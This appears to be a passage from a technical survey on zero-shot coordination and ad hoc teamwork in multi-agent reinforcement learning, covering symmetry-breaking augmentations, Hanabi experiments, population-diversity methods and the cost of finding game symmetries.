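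The original problem required unseen partners to come from the same algorithm, but later work also includes human players and partners trained by other methods. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) contrasts the two versions, adopts the broader one, and notes that it is closer to ad hoc teamwork. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes tests with partners from the same algorithm and from different ones.

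Whether tie-breaking counts as a success depends on the definition. If all partners are trained with the same algorithm, including a shared seed, the method is optimal. It does not help with a human partner, who has never run the hash network.

Muglich and colleagues keep the other-play objective and ask which relabellings it should use. In their analysis, the value reached in training matches the score when agents from independent designers play together only if all the best policies lie in one class. They also require the set of relabellings to come from a general rule that applies to every game. Otherwise, a designer could choose a set for a particular game that leaves one favourite policy unchanged and makes it the only answer, which amounts to agreeing on the policy itself.

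Because a game's symmetries limit what other-play can achieve, *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) also lets agents coordinate through shared attention during the episode. This signal doesn't depend on the symmetries, so it remains informative when no symmetry is left to use.

Hayler and colleagues come closest to the revised statement, using language models as the agents. The agents' designers share only a short, plain-language text of coordination principles. In one version, agents are told to avoid any signalling convention that an equivalent one could replace and any role assignment that could be flipped, which would exclude "player 2 copies player 1".

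Their experiments also show how unreliable a "natural" tie-break can be. In the game with the cat, the dog and the lamp, models that wrote complete strategies as code often broke the tie by alphabetical order. This should match the cat with "light off", but many of them matched it with "light on" because, according to Hayler and colleagues, they put "on" first. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1 and matched the cat with "light off". The order of the animals also depends on language, since the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

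With the shared text, the agents consistently removed the wall and took the safe 5 points. In a ten-round version of the game, they took the safe option in every round, which hurt them because they could have used early rounds to build a convention. Hayler and colleagues call this under-coordination and consider it a lesser fault than relying on an arbitrary convention. Under a strict reading of their text, players in the two-lever game could use neither "repeat" nor "switch", and players who guessed afresh in each round would average 0.

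## Symmetry-breaking augmentations: relabelling fixed partners

An agent that avoids arbitrary conventions gains nothing from a partner who uses one. Many partners cannot change their conventions, because they are people with settled habits or programs that someone else has already trained. Hammond and colleagues prepare an agent for such partners with symmetry-breaking augmentations (SBA). SBA leaves the partners' conventions intact but uses relabelling to change how they appear to the learner in each episode, so the learner has to find out what its current partner is doing.

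Their illustration is a traffic conductor learning to direct drivers. If every driver in training stops at red and goes on green, the conductor learns only that code. With random relabelling, the same drivers appear to stop and go on many colours.

The partners are fixed in that their networks no longer learn, but they can still react to what happens in a game. For example, the human-style Hanabi partners of Dizdarević and colleagues have a memory, so a surprising move can change how they play for the rest of that game.

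### The objective

In other-play, the partner is a relabelled copy of the learner's own team and changes as the learner improves. In SBA, it comes from a training set $\Pi^{\text{train}}$ of finished policies. The learner $\pi_A$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_j \sim \Pi^{\text{train}},\ \phi \sim \Phi}\big[J_{\text{AHT}}(\phi(\pi_A), \pi_j)\big]$$

where $J_{\text{AHT}}$ is the average return when the learner takes each seat in turn and members of team $\pi_j$ fill the others. The program draws the team $\pi_j$ and the mapping $\phi$ uniformly at random.

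Without $\phi$, this is an ordinary best response to the training set. Adding $\phi$ makes it a best response to a larger set that contains every symmetry-equivalent copy of each partner, so six Hanabi partners can become up to $6 \times 120 = 720$.

The copies of one partner share that partner's training time equally. In a set of six partners, one with a two-colour code has 20 copies, each of which gets $1/120$ of the training, while one that treats all colours alike remains a single policy and gets the full $1/6$. SBA therefore evens out the conventions within an equivalence class but does not change the balance between classes. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) addresses the imbalance between classes. It groups partners by how well they play with one another, then draws a group and a partner from that group, so a rare convention gets as much training time as a common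 one.

In the three-option game, suppose the only training partner always chooses A. The random swap makes this partner look like an A player half the time and a B player otherwise. If the game lasts one round, the learner's best choice is C, which earns 1, just as under other-play. If there are two rounds and the learner sees the partner's first choice, its best strategy is to choose C and then copy the partner, earning $1 + 2 = 3$. Choosing C twice would earn only 2. Adapting to a convention helps only if the learner can observe it and has time left to use it.

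### Why the program relabels the learner

The objective relabels the learner, although the aim is to vary the partners. As in two-player games, this has the same effect as applying the inverse mapping to all the teammates:

$$J(\phi(\pi_A^1), \pi_j^2, \dots, \pi_j^n) = J(\pi_A^1, \phi^{-1}(\pi_j^2), \dots, \phi^{-1}(\pi_j^n))$$

A random $\phi$ is as likely as its inverse, so the objective is the same whichever side the program relabels.

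Besides saving work and allowing for physical teammates, relabelling the learner ensures that its teammates still understand each other. Suppose two teammates in three-player Hanabi both use a red hint to mean "play your newest card". If a program turned red into blue for one and into green for the other, they would misread each other's hints, and the learner would train with a team that no longer works. Relabelling the learner cannot cause this, because the teammates still see the original game.

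### The training procedure

1. At the start of an episode, the program draws a partner team and a mapping $\phi$, and keeps both until the episode ends.
2. On the learner's turn, a wrapper relabels its observation with $\phi$ and translates its chosen action back with $\phi^{-1}$, as in other-play. The teammates see and act in the original labels.
3. The program stores the learner's relabelled observations and actions along with the rewards.
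4. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the learner from the stored records. The teammates do not change.

For example, suppose $\phi$ swaps red and green, and a partner hints red to mean "play your newest card". The learner sees a green hint. If it plays its newest card and scores, it learns that green can mean this. When the learner later hints green to ask for the same thing, the partner receives a red hint and plays its newest card.

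The learner needs to know how to play with the teammates, so the program discards the teammates' records, which show how to play with the learner.

Hammond and colleagues' description of step 3 conflicts with their pseudo-code. The pseudo-code stores the original observations and actions and applies $\phi$ only when the learner chooses an action. Training on those records would teach the learner an ordinary best response, because they contain the partners' conventions only in the original labels.

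Their Hanabi program runs many games in parallel. Each game keeps the same partner in every episode and redraws only the colour permutation. They spread the partners evenly over the games so that each partner provides the same amount of experience.

### Recognising a convention during play

The learner does not know which partner or mapping it has drawn, so it has to infer the convention from the episode so far. Suppose a Hanabi partner uses one colour to mean "play your newest card" and another to mean "discard your oldest". At the start, all 20 possible colour assignments are equally likely. Once the learner works out that red means "play", only four remain, one for each possible "discard" colour.

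A policy without memory cannot narrow down the options in this way unless the current observation contains the evidence. Otherwise, it can only choose the response that works best on average over all 20. For Hanabi, Hammond and colleagues therefore use a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step.

Experiments on other tasks support this choice. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) rewarded four agents for predicting one another's actions. When all four learned together, even agents that saw nothing scored about 9, close to the 9.97 of recurrent agents, because they had settled on a routine. When the researchers replaced two of the four with fixed players, the recurrent agents' score fell to 4.80.

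They then trained new agents alongside two fixed players that repeated a cycle of actions from a random starting point. Recurrent agents learned to identify the cycle, memoryless agents did worse, and agents that saw nothing failed. In ordinary Hanabi self-play, however, memoryless agents did almost as well as recurrent ones, so memory seems to matter most when the partner's behaviour is unknown.

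Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, studied how such a memory comes to represent a partner. In the cooking game Overcooked, partners differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and how fast they served, and the learner could assign them either job. A recurrent learner trained with many partners did better with unfamiliar ones than a memoryless learner or a recurrent learner trained with only one partner. The researchers could not read a partner's speeds from the network's memory at the start of an episode, but could do so more and more accurately as play went on. The memory held much less of this information if the learner had trained without being able to assign jobs. These partners differed in ability rather than convention, but the learner faced the same task of identifying an unknown partner.

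An agent that can see the history of play may still fail to adapt to its partner. In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) gave sequence models long records of play in Overcooked V2 and tested them with hand-written partners unlike those in training. The models often did worse than random baselines and hardly improved with more experience of a partner. Changing the length of the history did not fix this. The result does not directly apply to SBA, because these models learned by predicting recorded actions, whereas an SBA learner trains for reward with its partners.

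### Ten levers and two rounds

Hammond and colleagues first tested SBA on a small game that they could also solve by hand. In each of two rounds, both players pull one of ten levers, earning 1 if they choose the same lever and 0 otherwise. Before the second round, each player sees which lever the other pulled. The symmetries are the $10!$ permutations of the levers.

Each of the five training partners always pulls its own lever. The ten test partners cover all ten levers. The second-round observation shows the partner's first pull, so a small network without memory is enough.

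In training, an ordinary best response first pulls one of the five levers its partners use and matches one partner in five. It then copies its partner in the second round, for a training score of $0.2 + 1 = 1.2$. In the test, its first pull matches one partner in ten. In the second round it copies its partner if the partner pulled one of the five training levers, but fails on the other five because it never learned what to do after seeing them. Its test score is $0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6$.

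To the augmented learner, the partner's lever is equally likely to be any of the ten. The learner matches it one time in ten in the first round, and learns to copy it in the second, whichever lever it is. Its expected score is $0.1 + 1 = 1.1$ in both training and testing. Over 30 random seeds, both methods reached their predicted scores.

The same arithmetic gives the results for other numbers of training partners.

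| Training partners | Ordinary best response, training | Ordinary best response, test | Augmented learner, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 9 | 1.11 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

A single partner is enough for SBA here because the ten test partners all belong to one equivalence class. Relabelling would not prepare the learner for a partner that pulls one lever first and a different one second, because reordering the levers cannot turn "stay" into "switch". A learner that had only copied its partner would fail to match this partner's lever in the second round of every game.

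With five training partners, the ordinary best response earns 1.2 with a familiar partner and 0 with an unfamiliar one, while the augmented learner earns 1.1 with either. The ordinary best response therefore does better only if more than $1.1/1.2$, or about 92%, of the partners it meets are familiar.

This trade-off matters when real partners share a bias. Hammond and colleagues also relabel the partners at random in their tests, which makes the test set larger and reduces noise, but also makes every relabelled version of a convention equally common. That is reasonable for partners whose training runs broke symmetries at random. But where everyone drives on the right, training half the time with partners who drive on the left brings no benefit.

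### Adapting to conventions or dropping them

The two-round lever game also shows how SBA differs from other-play. With ten levers and interchangeable players, the best other-play rule is to pull the same lever again after a match and to choose at random between the two levers already pulled after a mismatch. The table gives each pairing's average score when the agents come from separate training runs.

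| | Partner that always pulls one lever | Other-play agent | Augmented learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Other-play agent** | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| **Augmented learner** | 1.1 | 0.65 | 0.2 |

The augmented learner is the best partner for someone who never changes levers, but two augmented learners do badly together because, after a mismatch, each copies the other's last pull, so they swap levers and miss again. They score only when their first pulls match. SBA therefore suits ad hoc teamwork, while other-play suits zero-shot coordination.

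Agents that avoid conventions may also be slow to pick one up later. *Towards Few-shot Coordination* (Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested Hanabi agents trained with off-belief learning (OBL), which teaches agents to interpret a partner's action only by what it literally reveals. These agents played well with one another but poorly with self-play agents, and they needed millions of further training samples to adapt to those partners. Ordinary Q-learning agents trained by self-play often adapted as quickly. All of these agents adapted by retraining with the new partner, whereas an SBA learner has to adapt within one episode without updating its network.

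Sriraman and colleagues criticise training with fixed partners, the standard practice that SBA follows, because it produces agents that always defer. Such an agent never trains with a partner who could change, so it adopts its partner's convention even if a better one is available to both. This does little harm within an equivalence class, where every copy of a convention is equally good once both players follow it, but the loss can be permanent when a better convention lies in another class. For example, if a partner starts on a lever worth 0.9 but would follow the learner to a lever worth 1, a learner that always copies will stay at 0.9.

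Their remedy is to add partners that can each follow only some conventions, so the learner has to probe what its partner can do before it leads or follows. In their experiments, agents trained this way did better than agents trained with existing methods when paired with partners that could follow several conventions.

An SBA learner may drop some conventions. If it gives a colour hint before it knows the partner's code, it risks an unwanted response. In Hanabi, learners trained on relabelled partners that used colour codes gave fewer colour hints than ordinary best responses did.

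### Predicting whether relabelling will help

Relabelling adds nothing to a training set whose members already treat equivalent options alike. Hammond and colleagues therefore propose a measure that researchers can compute before paying for training. Augmentation Impact is the average absolute change in cross-play score when one of two partners is relabelled:

$$\text{AugImp}(\Pi, \Phi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_1, \pi_2 \sim \Pi,\ \phi \sim \Phi}\big[\,|\mathrm{XP}(\pi_1, \pi_2) - \mathrm{XP}(\phi(\pi_1), \pi_2)|\,\big]$$

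An example population contains one A team and one B team from the three-option game. The two draws are independent, so a policy can be paired with itself.

| Pair | Score | Score after swapping A and B for the first player | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with A | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| A with B | −2 | 2 | 4 |
| B with A | −2 | 2 | 4 |
| B with B | 2 | −2 | 4 |

The swap changes every score by 4 and the identity changes none, so the Augmentation Impact is 2. Without the absolute value, the gains and losses would cancel to 0. If a C team replaces the B team, only the score for A paired with itself changes, and the Augmentation Impact falls to 0.5. With two C teams, it is 0.

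A population can have arbitrary conventions even when the value is 0. One example is the Hanabi rule that survived other-play, in which any colour hint means "play your fifth card". If two agents link colour hints to different card positions, the measure would correctly predict that relabelling won't help, but would not show that the agents are incompatible.

SBA can also bring a large benefit when the Augmentation Impact is low but positive. With the five training partners of the two-round lever game, the Augmentation Impact is 0.52 on a scale where a perfect score is 2, but SBA raises the test score from 0.6 to 1.1. Two partners on different levers score 0 together and usually still score 0 after one of them is relabelled, so the measure records no change even though the relabelled partner behaves differently. With ten partners, one for each lever, the Augmentation Impact is still 0.36,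 but SBA brings no gain because the ordinary learner has already encountered every lever in training. The measure depends only on the training population, so it cannot show which conventions the test partners will add.

Hammond and colleagues also examine the signed change for each pair. One pair of independently trained Q-learning agents in Hanabi worked together particularly well under one permutation of the colours, which suggests that they had learned similar codes with different colours.

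## What relabelled partners added in Hanabi, and which conventions they miss

To choose training partners for Hanabi, Hammond and colleagues computed the Augmentation Impact of four populations of trained agents that other researchers had put online. The populations consisted of 13 SAD agents, 12 independent Q-learning (IQL) agents, which treat their teammates as part of the environment, 12 other-play agents and 5 off-belief learning (OBL) agents. The SAD and IQL agents had much higher values than the others. Permuting the colours of one SAD agent often raised or lowered a pair's score by 8 points. They therefore expected relabelling to help most with SAD and IQL partners, and ran their main experiment on those.

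They split each population into training partners and held-out partners. A training set had one partner, six partners, or all but two of the population (11 SAD or 10 IQL agents). For sets of one, they used each agent in turn as the training partner. For the larger sets, they drew ten random splits. On each split they trained an ordinary best response and an augmented learner, and they scored any game that ended with a third error as zero.

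### Scores with held-out partners

| Training partners | Ordinary best response | Augmented learner | Games lost to a third error, ordinary | Games lost to a third error, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 SAD | 8.15 | 9.12 | 60% | 57% |
| 6 SAD | 13.09 | 15.40 | 39% | 28% |
| 11 SAD | 14.69 | 16.34 | 31% | 24% |
| 1 IQL | 11.52 | 11.84 | 41% | 40% |
| 6 IQL | 15.04 | 16.08 | 27% | 21% |
| 10 IQL | 15.34 | 15.95 | 25% | 21% |

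The gain was largest with six SAD partners, at 2.3 points. Hammond and colleagues checked each gain with a paired permutation test, which estimates how often a difference this large would arise if a coin toss decided which of the two scores in each split belonged to the augmented learner. Ten splits allow $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ sets of tosses, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is $2/1{,}024$, or about 0.002. The p-value for six SAD partners is 0.002, so the augmented learner must have scored higher in all ten splits. For six IQL partners it is 0.004, which is consistent with the augmented learner scoring slightly lower in one split. However, the splits reuse the same 12 or 13 agents, so they are not independent, and the p-values make the gains look more certain than they are.

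The evidence is weaker for a single training partner. In the main text, Hammond and colleagues call the one-partner gains significant at the 5% level. In the appendix, they report p = 0.021 for SAD but p = 0.187 for IQL, and write that a single IQL partner never produced a significant gain. The appendix is more credible, since the IQL gain of 0.32 points is small compared with standard errors of about 1 point.

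They also report scoring 2.93 points more than the best earlier result for six SAD partners, which was 12.47 points from a method called Generalized Beliefs. About 0.6 points of that gain came from newer training code, since the ordinary best response already scored 13.09.

With six other-play partners, relabelling made no significant difference. The ordinary best response scored 19.27 with held-out other-play agents and the augmented learner scored 19.39 (p = 0.164). This was expected from that population's low Augmentation Impact.

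The one-partner results also show that relabelling creates little variety on its own. A single SAD agent has up to 120 colour copies, and training on all of them raised the score from 8.15 to 9.12. Adding five other SAD agents instead, without relabelling, raised it to 13.09. But six relabelled partners scored higher than eleven ordinary ones (15.40 against 14.69), although the two scores were measured with different sets of held-out agents. Relabelling seems to help most when the partners already play in several different ways.

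### Adapting to partners or avoiding risk

The gain probably comes partly from augmented learners giving fewer colour hints. Hammond and colleagues found this drop in learners trained on SAD or IQL partners, but learners trained on other-play partners gave about as many colour hints with relabelling as without it. Colour hints are risky with partners whose conventions are unknown, and rank hints are safer because the relabelling doesn't change their meaning.

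The third-error rates support the same conclusion. Dividing an average score by the share of games without a third error gives the average score in those games. With six SAD partners, this is $13.09/0.61 \approx 21.5$ for the ordinary best response and $15.40/0.72 \approx 21.4$ for the augmented learner. With six IQL partners, it is 20.6 and 20.4. So the augmented learner finished more games but did not build taller stacks in them.

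A learner that recognised its partner's convention, as SBA intends, would lose fewer lives too, but it should also have scored more in the games it finished by using the partner's colour code. Its average score in finished games did not rise, though the rescued games may have been difficult ones that pulled the average down. On this evidence, the learner mostly learned caution. Training a second augmented learner without memory would test this directly. Memoryless agents do almost as well as recurrent ones in ordinary Hanabi self-play, so any large gap between the two learners would come from recognising partners during the game.

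SBA may not always lead to caution in Hanabi. Nekoei and colleagues found that training settings that control data diversity and the optimisation process strongly affect how well Hanabi agents adapt.

Hammond and colleagues also paired the learners trained on six partners with agents from populations they had never met.

| Trained on | Tested with | Ordinary best response | Augmented learner |
|---|---|---|---|
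| SAD | IQL | 15.22 | 16.71 |
| SAD | Other-play | 15.69 | 17.72 |
| SAD | OBL | 4.51 | 3.85 |
| IQL | SAD | 13.23 | 13.70 |
| IQL | Other-play | 15.71 | 16.42 |
| IQL | OBL | 5.73 | 5.50 |

For SAD-trained learners, all three changes are statistically significant, including the loss with OBL partners. For IQL-trained learners, only the gain with other-play partners is significant. Hammond and colleagues suggest that IQL conventions are too weak to prepare a learner for SAD partners. The biggest gain came with other-play agents, which themselves rely mostly on rank hints and so suit a cautious learner.

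### Partners who need colour hints

OBL agents suit it badly, because of how they learn to read a hint. In self-play, an agent may by chance take some action X more often when its partner holds a playable card. The partner plays the card, the team earns a point, and the reward turns the accident into a code. Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, explain how OBL breaks this loop:

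1. The agent takes an action in the real game, but the training program ignores the reward from that game.
2. The program samples a new set of hidden cards. They must fit everything the agent has seen, on the assumption that a player who moves at random took all the earlier actions.
3. It applies the agent's action to this invented game, lets the partner respond, and trains the agent on the rewards there.

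If X meant "playable" only by habit, the card in the invented game is usually unplayable, so following the habit gains no reward. A hint that reveals a card's colour or rank still helps, because the invented cards must match it. Researchers then repeat the training in levels, and at each level the agents train as if agents from the level below had taken the earlier actions. This lets agents infer more from one another's moves without picking up accidental codes.

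In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (Hui, Yu and colleagues, 2025), OBL agents from separate runs scored 23.80 points when paired with each other. When paired with 40 agents from four kinds of ordinary self-play, OBL scored 3.80, while plain self-play agents scored 7.68 with the same 40.

According to Hammond and colleagues, OBL agents know the colour of about 60 to 65% of the cards they play. They suspect that a learner that seldom hints colours leaves OBL partners without the information they need. Scores from Cui and colleagues support this. Their Rank Bot, an other-play agent that favours rank hints, scored 12.21 with an OBL agent, while their Color Bot, which got extra reward in training for colour hints, scored 22.52.

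Missing hints cannot be the whole explanation, though. An OBL partner that lacks information should wait, so the team should play fewer cards and score lower. Instead, the share of games lost to a third misplayed card rose from 65% to 70% when the SAD-trained learner had trained with relabelling, and the remaining games averaged about 13 points either way. The learner may have read OBL's literal hints as the codes its SAD partners used, but the experiment did not check this. The learner was a poor partner for OBL with or without relabelling, and the difference was inconclusive for learners trained with one or eleven SAD partners.

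### Conventions of a different kind

Rank Bot and Color Bot each score about 24 when paired with a copy of themselves, but only 4.5 to 4.8 when paired with each other, depending on seat order. No colour permutation can fix or reproduce this mismatch, because the two styles belong to different equivalence classes. An augmented learner trained only with partners like Rank Bot will therefore be as unprepared for Color Bot as an ordinary best response. Wider sets of relabellings, such as Muglich and colleagues' expected return symmetries, enlarge the equivalence classes but still leave some conventions outside each one.

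To get partners from different classes, researchers train new ones and reward them for being different from those they already have. The definition of "different" varies by method, and some methods reward a partner that is only a relabelled copy of an existing one.

#### Different trajectories

Trajectory diversity, or TrajeDi, trains $n$ partners along with a best response (BR) to all of them. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) gives the loss as

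$$-\Big[J(\text{BR}) + \alpha\,\text{JSD}_\gamma(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n) + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(J_{XP}(\text{BR}, \pi_i) + J(\pi_i)\big)\Big]$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is zero when all partners produce the same episodes with the same probabilities, and it grows as their episodes become easier to tell apart. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the divergence counts relative to the returns.

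A relabelled copy earns the full bonus. In the three-option game, an A team and a B team never produce the same episode, so their divergence is $\log 2$, the maximum for two policies. The divergence between an A team and a C team is also $\log 2$, so the term cannot distinguish a new label from a new kind of play. It can also reward trivial changes in behaviour. Cui and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that could collect the bonus by wiggling a finger at different moments instead of learning different ways to walk.

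Hui and colleagues' method, ScaPT, has a similar limitation. It simulates a population inside one network, with a small separate module for each partner, and rewards modules for choosing different actions in the same situation. Two modules can earn this reward by using the same convention with red and blue exchanged.

#### Incompatible partners

Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023), in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, reward a team for playing well with itself and badly with the others. Their method, LIPO, trains each team $\pi_A$ to maximise

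$$J_{SP}(\pi_A) - \lambda \max_{\pi_B} J_{XP}(\pi_A, \pi_B)$$

where $J_{SP}$ is the self-play return, $J_{XP}$ is the cross-play return, $\pi_B$ ranges over the rest of the population and $\lambda$ sets the weight on incompatibility. A difference now has to affect the score, so wiggling a finger earns nothing.

A relabelled copy can be the least compatible partner. If the population holds an A team, its relabelled copy, a B team, scores $2 - \lambda(-2) = 2 + 2\lambda$ and a C team scores $1 - \lambda$, so the method selects the copy at every positive $\lambda$. Once A and B are both present, a C team scores higher than a duplicate of A only if $\lambda$ is above 1.

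LIPO found more solutions than its rivals in small games. In a task where two agents must meet at one of four landmarks, its population of four teams covered all four landmarks. If those landmarks are interchangeable, like the equal levers, a program given the symmetry could have produced all four teams from one.

Charakorn and colleagues acknowledge that, as a side effect, their agents have a reason to act against any partner that behaves differently. Cui and colleagues measured this in Hanabi with a simplified LIPO. In a quarter of training games, they paired the learner with a fixed agent, the "repulser", and reversed the reward. The learners worked out which partner they had and then deliberately played cards they knew to be unplayable, between one and two and a half times per game on average. They caused 2.67 of the three lost lives in a typical game. These agents scored close to zero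 with almost every partner, which is evidence of sabotage rather than of a new convention.

#### Adversarial diversity

Cui and colleagues' method, ADVERSITY, removes the information a learner needs for sabotage. It extends OBL, which already invents a new game at every step. With some probability, at first 25%, ADVERSITY invents the game as if the repulser had taken all the earlier actions, lets the repulser respond, and reverses the reward. Otherwise it pairs the learner with itself. Because the partner can change from one step to the next, the learner cannot save its bad moves for the repulser. ADVERSITY's sabotage rate was below 0.1 per game for nearly every pairing, about the rate at which ordinary OBL agents make mistakes or risky bets.

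Cui and colleagues say that a reasonable policy should, among other things, respect the game's symmetries, and their method gains nothing from relabelled copies. If the repulser treats all colours alike, as Rank Bot does, permuting its colours gives the same policy, which scores well with the original and so earns no bonus. The OBL training also gives the learner no reason to single out a colour.

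Starting from Rank Bot, the method instead consistently produced agents that use colour hints to mark playable cards, a kind of partner that relabelling Rank Bot cannot produce. These agents scored about 24 with themselves and with one another across separate runs, but only 1.94 with Rank Bot. They scored about 20 with Color Bot, which was not used in their training.

The method gave less consistent results when it started from other agents. Adversaries of Color Bot from separate runs averaged 10.93 when paired with one another, and adversaries of the OBL agent averaged 8.33, so the runs had produced incompatible policies. Cui and colleagues name the amount of computation required as the main limitation, since it makes large populations impractical.

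#### Rational partners

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, argue that hiding the partner's identity cannot always stop sabotage, because sabotage can be advantageous even in a game with only one decision. In their example, player 1 picks a row and player 2 picks a column.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
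| **Bottom** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The top-left and bottom-right teams each earn 1, and mixed pairs earn 0. If the first team's column player moves to the middle, that team's own score drops by only 0.1, but the mixed pair of bottom and middle earns −1. A method that rewards low cross-play scores therefore favours the move. Yet the middle column scores less than the left one whichever row player 1 picks, so a player trying to score points would not choose it.

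Lauffer and colleagues require every policy to be a best response to at least one possible partner, which rules out the middle column. To enforce this, they give each agent a training partner called a manipulator. The agent is trained only to score well, mostly with its manipulator. The manipulator adjusts its play so that the policy the agent learns in response does badly with the other agents in the population.

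In one Overcooked kitchen, agents trained with ordinary adversarial diversity scored 240 in self-play and 1.25 in cross-play, because they blocked the plate dispenser when paired with an unfamiliar partner. With the rationality requirement, both scores were 240, so this kitchen has very little real diversity to find.

The requirement never excludes a relabelled copy, though. If $\pi$ is a best response to some partner $\pi'$, then $\phi(\pi)$ is a best response to $\phi(\pi')$, because relabelling both players preserves every return. In another of their tests, agents collect red or green coins on a grid and earn a point when they meet and show the same colour. The two trained agents settled on different colours. Both colours earn the same number of points, so these appear to be two copies of one convention, and swapping the colours in one would have produced the other without the extra training.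 That training took about three times as long as ordinary adversarial diversity. The Hanabi tests used only reduced decks with three or four colours and ranks.

### Using both kinds of variety

The two approaches complement each other, since training for diversity can supply one partner from each class and relabelling can supply the rest of the class with almost no extra computation. Recent work on populations has mostly pursued trained diversity. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* trains a separate TrajeDi population for each of several modified reward functions and has the resulting best responses vote on every action. Hui and colleagues make the population larger without relabelling its members. In five-player Hanabi, ScaPT's score with unfamiliar self-play agents rose from 6.18 with two simulated partners to 11.35 with five, hardly changed with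 eight, and fell to 9.10 with fifteen. Adding more partners learned by the network did not keep adding useful variety.

A combined method would also need to stop rewarding relabelled copies of a team. LIPO could do this by comparing teams under their best relabelling, replacing $J_{XP}(\pi_A, \pi_B)$ with $\max_\phi J_{XP}(\pi_A, \phi(\pi_B))$. In the three-option game, a B team would then score $2 - 2\lambda$ next to an A team, the same as a second A team, and a C team would score higher than either once $\lambda$ passed 1. The population would hold A and C, and random relabelling during the learner's training would add B. In Hanabi, this comparison would require up to 120 cross-play estimates for every pair of teams, although a smaller random sample of permutations might be enough.

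Even a population without duplicates may lack the partners a learner needs. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) argues that incompatibility is a heuristic with no clear link to robustness, and shows that optimising for it can fail to discover some teammate policies.

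## Learning symmetries when none are given or none exist

Other-play and SBA need a list of the game's equivalence mappings. Researchers could write this list by hand for Hanabi, because the rules make it obvious that the five colours are interchangeable. In many games the symmetries are less obvious, and computing them from the game's description is hard. In other games, even a complete list would not help, because the best teams settle on incompatible conventions that no equivalence mapping turns into one another.

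### The cost of finding exact mappings

Narayanamurthy and Ravindran (2008), in *On the Hardness of Finding Symmetries in Markov Decision Processes*, studied the problem for a single agent that sees the whole state. They proved that it is as hard as graph isomorphism, in the sense that a fast algorithm for either problem would give a fast algorithm for the other. Their method turns the decision problem into a graph:

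1. Each state becomes a point, and an arrow joins one state to another if some action can lead there.
2. Each arrow carries a list of probabilities and a list of rewards, with one entry per action.
3. The program sorts both lists by size, which removes the names of the actions.
4. A graph solver looks for rearrangements of the points that leave the sorted lists unchanged.
5. For each rearrangement, the program works out which actions must change places in each state.

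A state with $k$ interchangeable actions allows $k!$ ways of relabelling them, so listing every relabelling could be very slow. Narayanamurthy and Ravindran avoid this by recording only which groups of actions correspond. Their symmetries may relabel actions differently in each state, whereas an equivalence mapping uses one relabelling for the whole game. Researchers have also turned the search for symmetries into a graph problem for games with several agents and partial observations.

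Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for graph isomorphism. *Deterministic $n^{O(\log n)}$ Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions* (Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz, 2026) proves a worst-case running time of $n^{O(\log n)}$ for graphs with $n$ points, whereas the earlier bound had the square of $\log n$ in the exponent. The algorithm also returns generators, a small set of symmetries that produce all the others when combined. Two generators are enough for Hanabi's 120 colour permutations: swapping red and blue, and moving all five colours one place along a cycle.

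Existing solvers usually run much faster than the worst case, and Narayanamurthy and Ravindran used one to find symmetries in practice. For large games, the graph is too large to build because it needs a point for every state. A Hanabi deck alone has about $10^{56}$ distinguishable orders.

Designers who choose symmetries by judgement can miss some. In Overcooked V2, researchers apply other-play by swapping two recipe ingredients. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), agents trained this way still formed conventions about fixed positions in the kitchen when their observations revealed where they stood. The ingredient swap apparently left out some relevant symmetries.

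### Clashing codes without an exact symmetry

In the game with the cat, the dog and the lamp, a small change to the rewards can remove every useful symmetry. In the equal-reward form, using the lamp carries no penalty, removing the wall loses 5 points, and Bob gains 10 for a correct guess or loses 10 for a wrong one, whichever pet it is.

Swapping "cat" and "dog" is an equivalence mapping, and so is swapping "on" and "off". Either swap turns the code "on means dog" into "on means cat". Under other-play, Bob therefore uses the same code as Alice half the time and the opposite code the other half. Signalling with the lamp earns 0 on average and removing the wall earns 5, so the agents learn to remove the wall.

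Muglich and colleagues use a version of the game with unequal rewards, in which a correct guess earns 10 for the cat and 11 for the dog. Switching the lamp on earns 0.01 and leaving it off earns nothing. Alice can also quit for 1 point, and Bob can quit for 0.5. If both pets are equally likely, the returns without the lamp's 0.01 are as follows.

| What the players do | Average return |
|---|---|
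| Use the lamp with the same code | 10.5 |
| Use the lamp with opposite codes | −10 |
| Remove the wall | 5.5 |
| Alice quits | 1 |

Neither swap is an equivalence mapping now. Swapping the pets turns a reward of 10 into 11, and swapping "on" and "off" moves the 0.01 penalty to the wrong action. Muglich and colleagues attribute the lack of symmetries to the pets' unequal rewards, but those alone would not remove every symmetry. Without the lamp penalty, swapping "on" and "off" would still preserve the game and connect the two codes.

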